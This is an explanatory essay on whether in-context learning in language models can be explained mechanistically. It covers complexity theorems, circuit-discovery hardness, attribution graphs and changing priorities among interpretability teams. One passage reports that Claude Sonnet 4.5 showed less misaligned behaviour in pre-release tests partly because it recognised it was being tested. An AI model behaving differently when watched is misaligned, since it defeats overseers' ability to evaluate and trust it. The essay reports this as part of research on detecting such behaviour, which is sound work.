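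The argument assumes that people need a compact description of a system to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a capable network has one, because most of its information comes from the world, which is full of unrelated details. For example, people know facts about balloons that don't follow from any general principle, such as that they are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that one in a famous song is red.

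Games show the same contrast. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following just three rules. Strong play at Go seems to need so many rules that nobody knows the number, and any short list omits much that would improve a player's results. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, these attempts had not readily reduced the networks below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed networks were no easier to understand.

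They conclude that researchers should, for now, explain the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, all of which can be described briefly. They tentatively hold that trained networks cannot be described compactly, but say someone may yet find a language for doing so. If that is impossible, they say, researchers should look for a proof.

This argument relies on the compression standard, and much of its evidence is that nobody had managed to compress the networks. But according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's description length typically falls when it stops relying on memorised examples and begins to generalise, so training doesn't always add detail. The best-known cases, though, are small networks trained on arithmetic, where there is a short rule to find, so they are weaker evidence about tasks that may have no such rule.

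### When the network is itself a learner

Lillicrap and Kording divide a trained network into a short recipe and a large amount of data. A network that learns in context can contain the same division, with the learner as the recipe and the prompt as the data. The Markov network that generalizes, for example, applies a short counting rule to the prompt to get each new chain's transition table. Lillicrap and Kording's reasoning therefore gives some grounds for optimism about explaining a learner, even if the functions it returns are complicated.

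The optimism depends on what the learner contains. The Markov network trained on 32 chains stores their tables in its weights. The researchers drew those tables at random, so they almost certainly can't be compressed much. But the procedure that uses them is short, and an explanation can describe that procedure and treat the tables as data.

A language model probably falls between these two cases. The lookup that Gao and Gao describe is short, but it depends on the model's ability to make a vast number of distinctions, such as between complaints and compliments or animals and foods. Much of this is knowledge of the balloon kind. We would need all of it to predict the label for every possible sentence, but we can explain how the model learns from demonstrations by taking it as given that the model recognises complaints and explaining what happens next.

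The two can't be completely separated, because the learner's prior includes which classes the model can use and how hard it is to flip familiar labels. If these facts follow no pattern, a complete account of the learner has to list them. The list could be far too long for anyone to hold in mind, but researchers could still measure its entries one at a time.

### Theorems about simple explanations

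Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for mathematically provable limits. Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a second function g that should match it. K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

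This rules out very little, because an explanation that is wrong about one prompt in a trillion is compatible with the theorem. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program for f, which may be much shorter than the weights. A network with four billion weights might only return the larger of two numbers. A program of a few hundred bits could do the same, so a perfect explanation could be about a hundred million times shorter than the network. Nobody knows K(f) for a language model, so nobody knows how close present explanations are to the limit.

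Rao considers random functions, in which a coin toss decides the answer, yes or no, for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. Rao's proof shows that, for almost every such function, any explanation up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For a function with 1,024 inputs, that limit is roughly 170 bits. Rao claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, which is too strong, because an explanation that stores 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs.

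If a model reliably answers new prompts correctly, its answers follow a pattern in the task, so it is not a random function on those prompts. Other parts of its behaviour, such as its mistakes on ambiguous queries, may still be close to random. If so, an explanation can only list those parts or leave them out.

Rao also considers functions that change slowly as their inputs change. One way to explain such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small cells and give one value for each. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output changes no faster than the input, and the explanation must be accurate to within 0.1. With two inputs this takes 64 cells, and with ten it takes about a trillion. Rao infers that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. But these counts apply only to this method. The average of ten inputs, for example, also changes slowly, and it can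 be described in one line.

A single value is accurate enough near any one input, so Rao expects local explanations to be much shorter than global ones. Similarly, explaining the function learned from one prompt is never harder than explaining the learner. These theorems do not show how much harder the learner is to explain, because that depends on the particular model.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

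A good explanation might exist but take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed the search for circuits in MLPs, treating every neuron as a separate component. Among other questions, they asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network on an input x.

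Trying every set of neurons would answer this, but each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists usually call such problems tractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The circuit question is in NP, because checking a proposed circuit only requires running it on x. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

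The question is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Then there may be no quick way even to check a proposed circuit, because the check must rule out a failure on every input. This version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. A full account of in-context learning resembles this version more closely, because it should hold for any set of demonstrations.

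| Task | One known input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that bring about a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that overlap with every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
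| Check that ablating any k neurons from a given set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. In a coNP problem, an algorithm can quickly confirm the answer "no". For example, one ablation that changes the output is enough to show that a network is not robust.

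Approximation doesn't help much. For the first four tasks, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, and that none can guarantee getting within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. Keeping networks shallow doesn't help either. It would help if the problem were fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in depth, meaning that some algorithm was slow only in the number of layers. But for these tasks the search is at least W[1]-hard with respect to depth and several other quantities. An algorithm that was slow only in those quantities would lead to an algorithm for Clique, the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another, that was slow only in k. Most experts think no such algorithm exists.

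Some useful searches are easy. Deleting neurons from the whole network one at a time is enough to find a working circuit with an indispensable neuron. Once every neuron is gone, the network no longer gives its normal output, so some deletion must have changed the output. The circuit just before that deletion works, and the neuron deleted next is indispensable to it. Repeatedly halving the range in which the change occurs makes the search very fast. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B-Base, it would take about 11 runs.

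The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automatic method, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect, gives interesting results because it is well suited to this easier problem. This would also explain why such methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail on new inputs. Testing for backups is also feasible if researchers suspect only a small set of neurons, however large the network.

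### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All these hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Adolfi and colleagues assume that P ≠ NP and, for the results about depth and similar quantities, that FPT ≠ W[1].

Many other hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to ETH, there is some c > 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn). OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

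2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but much faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

Adolfi and colleagues did not rely on ETH, so their results stand. ETH is connected to them only indirectly. It implied that FPT and W[1] are different, so refuting it removes one argument for that assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that refuting ETH does not refute this weaker assumption, and uses the assumption to recover many lower bounds that researchers had derived from ETH.

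The new algorithms offer no practical help with circuit discovery. They could in theory speed it up, since researchers can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That threshold far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

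### Why trained networks may be easier

Worst-case hardness means that every fast algorithm fails on some networks. Proofs of it typically build a network around a hard puzzle, so that finding the circuit would also solve the puzzle. There is no obvious reason for training on text to produce such networks. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet existing programs work reasonably well on many practical instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these programs for the circuit problems that are NP-complete.

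They also note that a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a search hard. A road map contains an enormous number of routes, but navigation software quickly finds the shortest. The number of possible circuits in a language model is therefore not evidence that nobody can find the right one.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. In a redundant network, for example, many different circuits may work, so a search is more likely to find one. But they think the evidence so far is against this, because automatic methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful or disagree with one another. This evidence is ambiguous because some of the disagreement comes from the choice of ablation and score, as it did for the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small.

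Researchers can also use knowledge that a general search algorithm lacks. Gao and Gao, for example, knew from their paired prompts what information to look for and where it entered the network. They did not try to find the smallest possible circuit. The theorems are a serious obstacle to building an automatic method that is guaranteed to find a minimal circuit in any network, but they do not show that any particular language model lacks a good explanation or that researchers cannot find it.

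### Prompts that can produce any function

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix (a series of vectors placed before the input). A transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length can do the same for functions that turn one sequence into another. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related result, that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. If a prompt can make a model compute almost any function, it might seem that no short explanation could cover everything the model can do.

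A toy version shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a head has to compute x² for x between 0 and 1. The prefix holds eleven points k = 0, 0.1, …, 1, each with the value k². The head gives each point the score

2xk − k²

This equals x² − (x − k)², so the nearest point always gets the highest score. If the head attends only to that point, it returns 0.25 for x = 0.52, while the correct answer is 0.2704. With 101 points, it returns the correct answer to four decimal places. With different stored values, the same head would approximate sin x or the price of a train ticket by distance.

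This head can be explained in one sentence: it finds the nearest stored point and returns its value. Everything specific to x² is in the prefix. In general, the shortest description of a learned function is never much longer than a description of the learner plus the prompt, because the two together determine the function. A complicated function therefore needs either a complicated learner or a long prompt. Petrov and colleagues also bound the prefix length needed for a given accuracy.

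A universal learner could still have a short explanation, even though it can learn infinitely many functions and no short list could cover them. Engineers can explain how a programming language's interpreter works without listing every program it can run.

These proofs are also weak evidence about learning from demonstrations. Someone who already knows the target function chooses the prefix, whereas a learner has to work out the function from examples. The networks are often artificial too. One construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompt by replacing the usual activation function in the first layer with a specially designed one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) concerns universality in transformers with random weights. If even those can approximate any function, universality, like the identity that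 Dherin and colleagues proved, cannot explain why some models learn from their prompts and others do not.

If a model is universal, meaning that it can run any program, and it can write without a length limit, no algorithm can determine for every prompt whether the model will ever stop. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Real models stop at some maximum length, so anyone can find out what they do by running them. It is still uncertain whether there is a way to find out that takes less computation.

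### Computations without a shortcut

For some processes, there may be no faster way to find the outcome than to simulate every step. Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined the idea and proved that, under their definition, no method can compute an irreducible process's nth state faster than simulating the process.

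A process that looks complicated may still be reducible. Suppose that at each step, every cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. If the row starts with a single 1, an intricate pattern soon forms, but a formula gives the value of every cell directly. After n steps, the cell reached from the start by k moves right and n − k moves left is 1 exactly when the binary forms of k and n − k have no 1 in the same place. For n = 6 and k = 2, k is 010 and n − k is 100, so the cell is 1. For k = 3, both are 011, so the cell is 0. Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 110, a similarly simple rule that can carry out any computation.

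*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies this reasoning to neural networks. It holds that there is "likely no shortcut" to their learning and processing, so researchers have to train and run a network to find out what it does. The argument assumes a strict version of the prediction standard, under which an explanation has to predict a network's behaviour in detail with less work than running the network.

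The broad behavior of a process can be predictable even if its details are irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found predictable properties in automata that appeared to be irreducible. Some outcomes of training are also predictable. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts whether a small network will memorize or generalize under conditions left out of the fit, so no one has to train a network under those conditions to get a prediction. The formula doesn't predict individual weights, but few people want an explanation to do that.

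Irreducibility is also a more serious possibility when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning, each depending on the words before it, than when it produces a single label. Qwen3-4B-Base produces each label in one pass through 36 layers, so there is no long process to skip.

A network that performs an irreducible task need not be irreducible itself. Suppose a prompt gives examples of Rule 110, and a model correctly works out what happens to 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps. Predicting its answer might require all one million updates, but someone who knows that the model follows Rule 110 can do them without the model. A model with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations for a single token, so the prediction would take thousands of times less computation than running the model.

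To show that a trained model is irreducible, researchers would have to rule out every description of its behaviour that requires less computation. Proving that a computation has no shortcut is extremely difficult, and P versus NP, for example, is still unsolved. Failure to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists. For 27 years nobody found an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and hundreds of results assumed that there was none.

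To test for irreducibility in practice, researchers could build the best predictors they can with different amounts of computation, from simple formulas to smaller networks, and measure how often each matches the model on new prompts. If every kind of predictor did little better than chance until it used about as much computation as the model, that would be good evidence that the model's behavior on those prompts is irreducible.

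The labelling task would almost certainly fail this test for irreducibility. With six demonstrations per class, Qwen retrieves the right label 96 per cent of the time. A small program that reliably distinguished complaints from compliments and looked up the matching label would match Qwen's answers about as often, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Any irreducible behaviour on this task would have to be in the remaining 4 per cent, or in the exact probabilities Qwen gives to "foo" and "bar".

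## What better tools have and have not explained since 2022

If limited tools are the obstacle to explaining in-context learning, better tools should let researchers explain more of it. In 2022, the evidence that induction heads matter in large models was mostly correlational. By November 2026, Gao and Gao could name heads for each step of the labelling task. But they relied mainly on activation patching, which researchers already had in 2022, so much of that progress came from more work with an old tool. Newer methods are meant to trace a model's calculation without starting from a guess about it, or to make the model itself easier to read.

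### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead a model to one answer on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them. Only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the last word was 'Aunt'". Each active feature becomes a node in the graph, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. Error nodes stand for what the features fail to reproduce.

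The researchers freeze attention so that the contributions add up. They record how each head divided its attention on the prompt and treat those weights as constants. The graph then shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. On the labelling prompt, it might show that the final "bar" came from earlier "bar" tokens, which is unsurprising. It would not explain the hard part, which is why the heads attended to the labels that followed complaints.

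Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, admit that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. Their remedy starts from a head's attention score before the softmax, which is

score = h_qᵀ W h_k

Here h_q is the residual stream at the attending token, h_k is the stream at the token it might attend to, and W comes from the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of features plus an error, the score is a sum of one term for each pair of features, plus terms for constants and errors. Suppose a "complaint" feature has strength 2 at the final arrow, a "follows a complaint" feature has strength 3 at a label token, and W gives the pair a weight of 0.5. The pair then contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the whole score is 4 and other pairs of features contribute 0.4, the remaining 0.6, or 15 per cent, is unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key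 Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the same additivity to measure how much of a head's score its features leave unexplained.

Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each arrow. The number of routes through the heads from one feature to another grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore described the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. The drawback is that the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, and an arrow may hold only for the prompt being studied.

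### What tracing attention showed

One test prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". On the standard account of induction heads, the model attends to whatever followed the earlier "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found a broader search, in which a small set of heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had prepared for this at "Sally" by attending to a preceding title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr".

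The researchers then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where the important heads (between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads) compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate. This is good causal evidence, and it fits the earlier causal scrubbing result that the textbook description of induction heads was too narrow.

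The researchers also used the method to study how the model checks statements, such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the stated colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' inputs flipped the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence for the guess that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

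Tracing explains only part of how a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature, and moving the feature to another option changes the model's choice. But error nodes hide much of how the model decides that 1945 is correct, arguably the most interesting step.

Even where the features are clear, the method explains a head's score for only one pair of tokens, while attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A label with a score of 4 gets most of the attention if every other token scores 1, and very little if several score 8. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also set aside the effect of word order in the "Sally" example. Their results are case studies of single prompts, with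 no overall figure for how much of the computation they explain. They list in-context learning among the subjects they still want to study.

### Models that are easier to read

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For a simple task, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part the task did not need and examined the remaining connections one by one. This is a small case of using context, because the model has to get the right mark from the prompt, but the model does not learn a new task from the prompt.

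At a given size, sparser models were less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results on ordinary models were preliminary, so the method mostly explains networks trained to be explainable. Each circuit also covers only one task and leaves the rest of the network undescribed.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why the weights of an ordinary transformer can be hard to read even when its features are clear. A model has more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features overlap. Three features in two dimensions can at best point 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair a dot product of −0.5. A component that reads one of them also reacts to the other two, even if they never occur together. In the weights, these reactions look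 like real connections. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find such "interference weights" and measure whether each one helps or harms. If researchers could identify them reliably, they might be able to delete them and keep the circuit that the model actually uses, which would make the problem a limit of the tools.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks were never as tangled as researchers feared. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.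 A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that neurons activate sparsely, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they fire.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata also accepts that the figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one treats as a single job. Still, readable neurons could help explain how the early layers tell complaints from compliments, a part of the labelling task that Gao and Gao took as given.

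They would help less with the rest, because information about the demonstrations can reach the final arrow only through attention heads. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe HeadVis, a tool for studying heads, and explain that heads are harder to visualise than neurons. A head combines two circuits, one for where to attend and one for what to copy, and works across the whole prompt. It can also behave quite differently on broad text than on one dataset, so a head that reads labels in Gao and Gao's prompts may do other things on other text.

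### The cases left open in 2024

Anwar and colleagues' list was about prompts that do more than pair familiar inputs with answers. Instructions, which the broader definition of in-context learning includes, now have a partial mechanistic account. Chen and colleagues gave three models prompts that stated a rule for answering, then changed only the content of the rule and recorded the resulting difference in the residual stream. Inserting that difference into a run with the altered rule restored the original rule's behaviour in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, while mismatched differences restored it in 15 per cent on average. The same procedure worked less well, in 71 to 93 per cent of cases, for passages of evidence that the answer was supposed to rely on.

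They also derived an approximate formula for how the rule changes the log probability of the next token:

change ≈ Σ (sensitivity · change in what attention copies from the rule)

The formula sums contributions over layers and positions. A rule can fail to affect the answer because these contributions are small or because they cancel. For example, contributions of 0.6 and −0.5 add up to only 0.1, while two contributions of 0.2 add up to 0.4. This helps explain how a model can represent a rule without following it. But the formula combines all the heads in a layer, so it does not show which heads carry the rule or how the model interprets it.

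Kamath and colleagues supply some of the missing detail for one short instruction, the French for "The opposite of 'small' is". When they suppressed the features for "opposite" at the query position, the model began to predict "small" and its synonyms. This identifies a signal that following the instruction depends on, though only for this kind of request.

The theory of Tong and colleagues covers many more instructions but does not mention any part of the network. For instructions that training paired with the intended task, and enough demonstrations N, it bounds the gap between the model's probability for an answer, M, and the correct probability, p:

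|M − p| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

If α is 0.7, each further demonstration roughly halves the first term. The second term, ε, measures how far the model departs from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and adding demonstrations does not remove it. A mechanistic account would have to explain where ε comes from.

Wessel's circuit for word patterns and the work on off-by-one addition partly explain how a model does novel tasks, which it seems to do by recombining operations it already has. Neither explains the slow improvement over 50 to 100 demonstrations that de Wynter measured on formal tasks. It is much less clear which existing operations would help with those tasks.

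To use feedback, a model would need more than the labelling circuit. Suppose the prompt records that the model labelled a complaint "foo" and the user replied "wrong". Gao and Gao's reader heads attend to labels that followed complaints, so on their own they would copy "foo" again. Some other component would have to mark that label as rejected.

If "foo" and "bar" swap meanings halfway through a prompt, the old labels still match the query. If the readers gave every matching label equal weight, the model would change its answer only after more new demonstrations than old ones. The readers give more weight to recent demonstrations, which should shorten the delay, but Gao and Gao's attention formula omits this weighting and so cannot predict by how much. Neither Gao and Gao's circuit nor Wessel's explains how the model selects a procedure when a prompt mixes several tasks, such as labelling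 and translation.

### Complete explanation or quicker returns

Some of the researchers best placed to fill these gaps have turned to other work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They wrote that even a near-complete account still felt "far out of reach", though they could not rule out that more time and investment would achieve it and did not think that everyone should stop trying.

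The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features. Researchers had been judging these networks by how closely a small number of features reproduced the activations. The error fell, but the team could not tell what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. Their main lesson was that practical tests were a more informative measure of progress. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false.

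Nanda and colleagues also argue that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour was zero, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a vector that represented this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how the model computed the vector. One critic replied in the comments that scientists rarely know in advance what a discovery will be good for, so choosing work by its expected use steers them away from the most important results.

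Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Several of the reasons are about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less, and developers need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. But Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

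*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. This rewards informative descriptions, but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. For the labelling prompt, a good translation of the vector at the final arrow might mention a complaint and the label "bar", which would describe the result of the lookup without explaining how the heads performed it.

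ARC is still pursuing full mechanistic explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every such surprising result. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so an automatic search could explain what training has produced. The director gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

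The debate over priorities tends to conflate the two bets. If the first is wrong, there is a fundamental limit to what can be explained. If only the second is wrong, explanations exist but may take too long to find. The historical argument for the first bet is weaker than it looks, because the phenomena people discovered by hand may be unusually easy to explain, whereas in-context learning came out of training on a vast amount of text.

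A change of priorities is therefore weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible. Suppose a team would give up on one with 90 per cent probability if it were impossible, and with 70 per cent probability if it were possible but slow. If we began by thinking the two equally likely, learning that the team had given up would raise the probability of impossibility to only 56 per cent. The teams' reports of their attempts are more informative, because the teams had skilled staff, large budgets and full access to their models. These reports suggest that a complete account of a large model is not close, but the DeepMind statement and ARC's odds are both compatible with one existing.

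Expert opinion also changes quickly. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes interpretability pioneer Chris Olah as suggesting that much of what is inside neural networks may be impossible to observe. It also notes that Cammarata once left interpretability research, pessimistic about its future.

### The forecast of a theory of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are much more confident. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks train, which they call "learning mechanics". Researchers can write down a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step, which is more access than most sciences have to their subject. They think a theory is still hard to find because these ingredients interact in complicated ways and nobody has a simple description of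 real data.

Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws that predict a model's performance from its size and training data, and patterns that recur in very different networks. They also point to limits, such as infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics is easier. Physics made progress in similar ways. For example, a gas is easier to describe when it has a very large number of particles.

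This forecast conflicts less with the change of priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic than it seems. Those teams doubted they could soon describe all the mechanisms in a finished model, whereas Simon and colleagues want to predict broad averages. They compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world, and they leave the detailed study of mechanisms to interpretability researchers, whose work they liken to biology.

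For in-context learning, a theory of this kind might predict when the ability appears in training, how many tasks it takes to produce a general learner and whether the learner lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula already predicts some of this for small networks. The theory would not need to identify the heads that connect a complaint to "bar". It may also fit the best-understood examples poorly. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted systems, and the most complete explanations of in-context learning so far are of small networks trained on artificial data.
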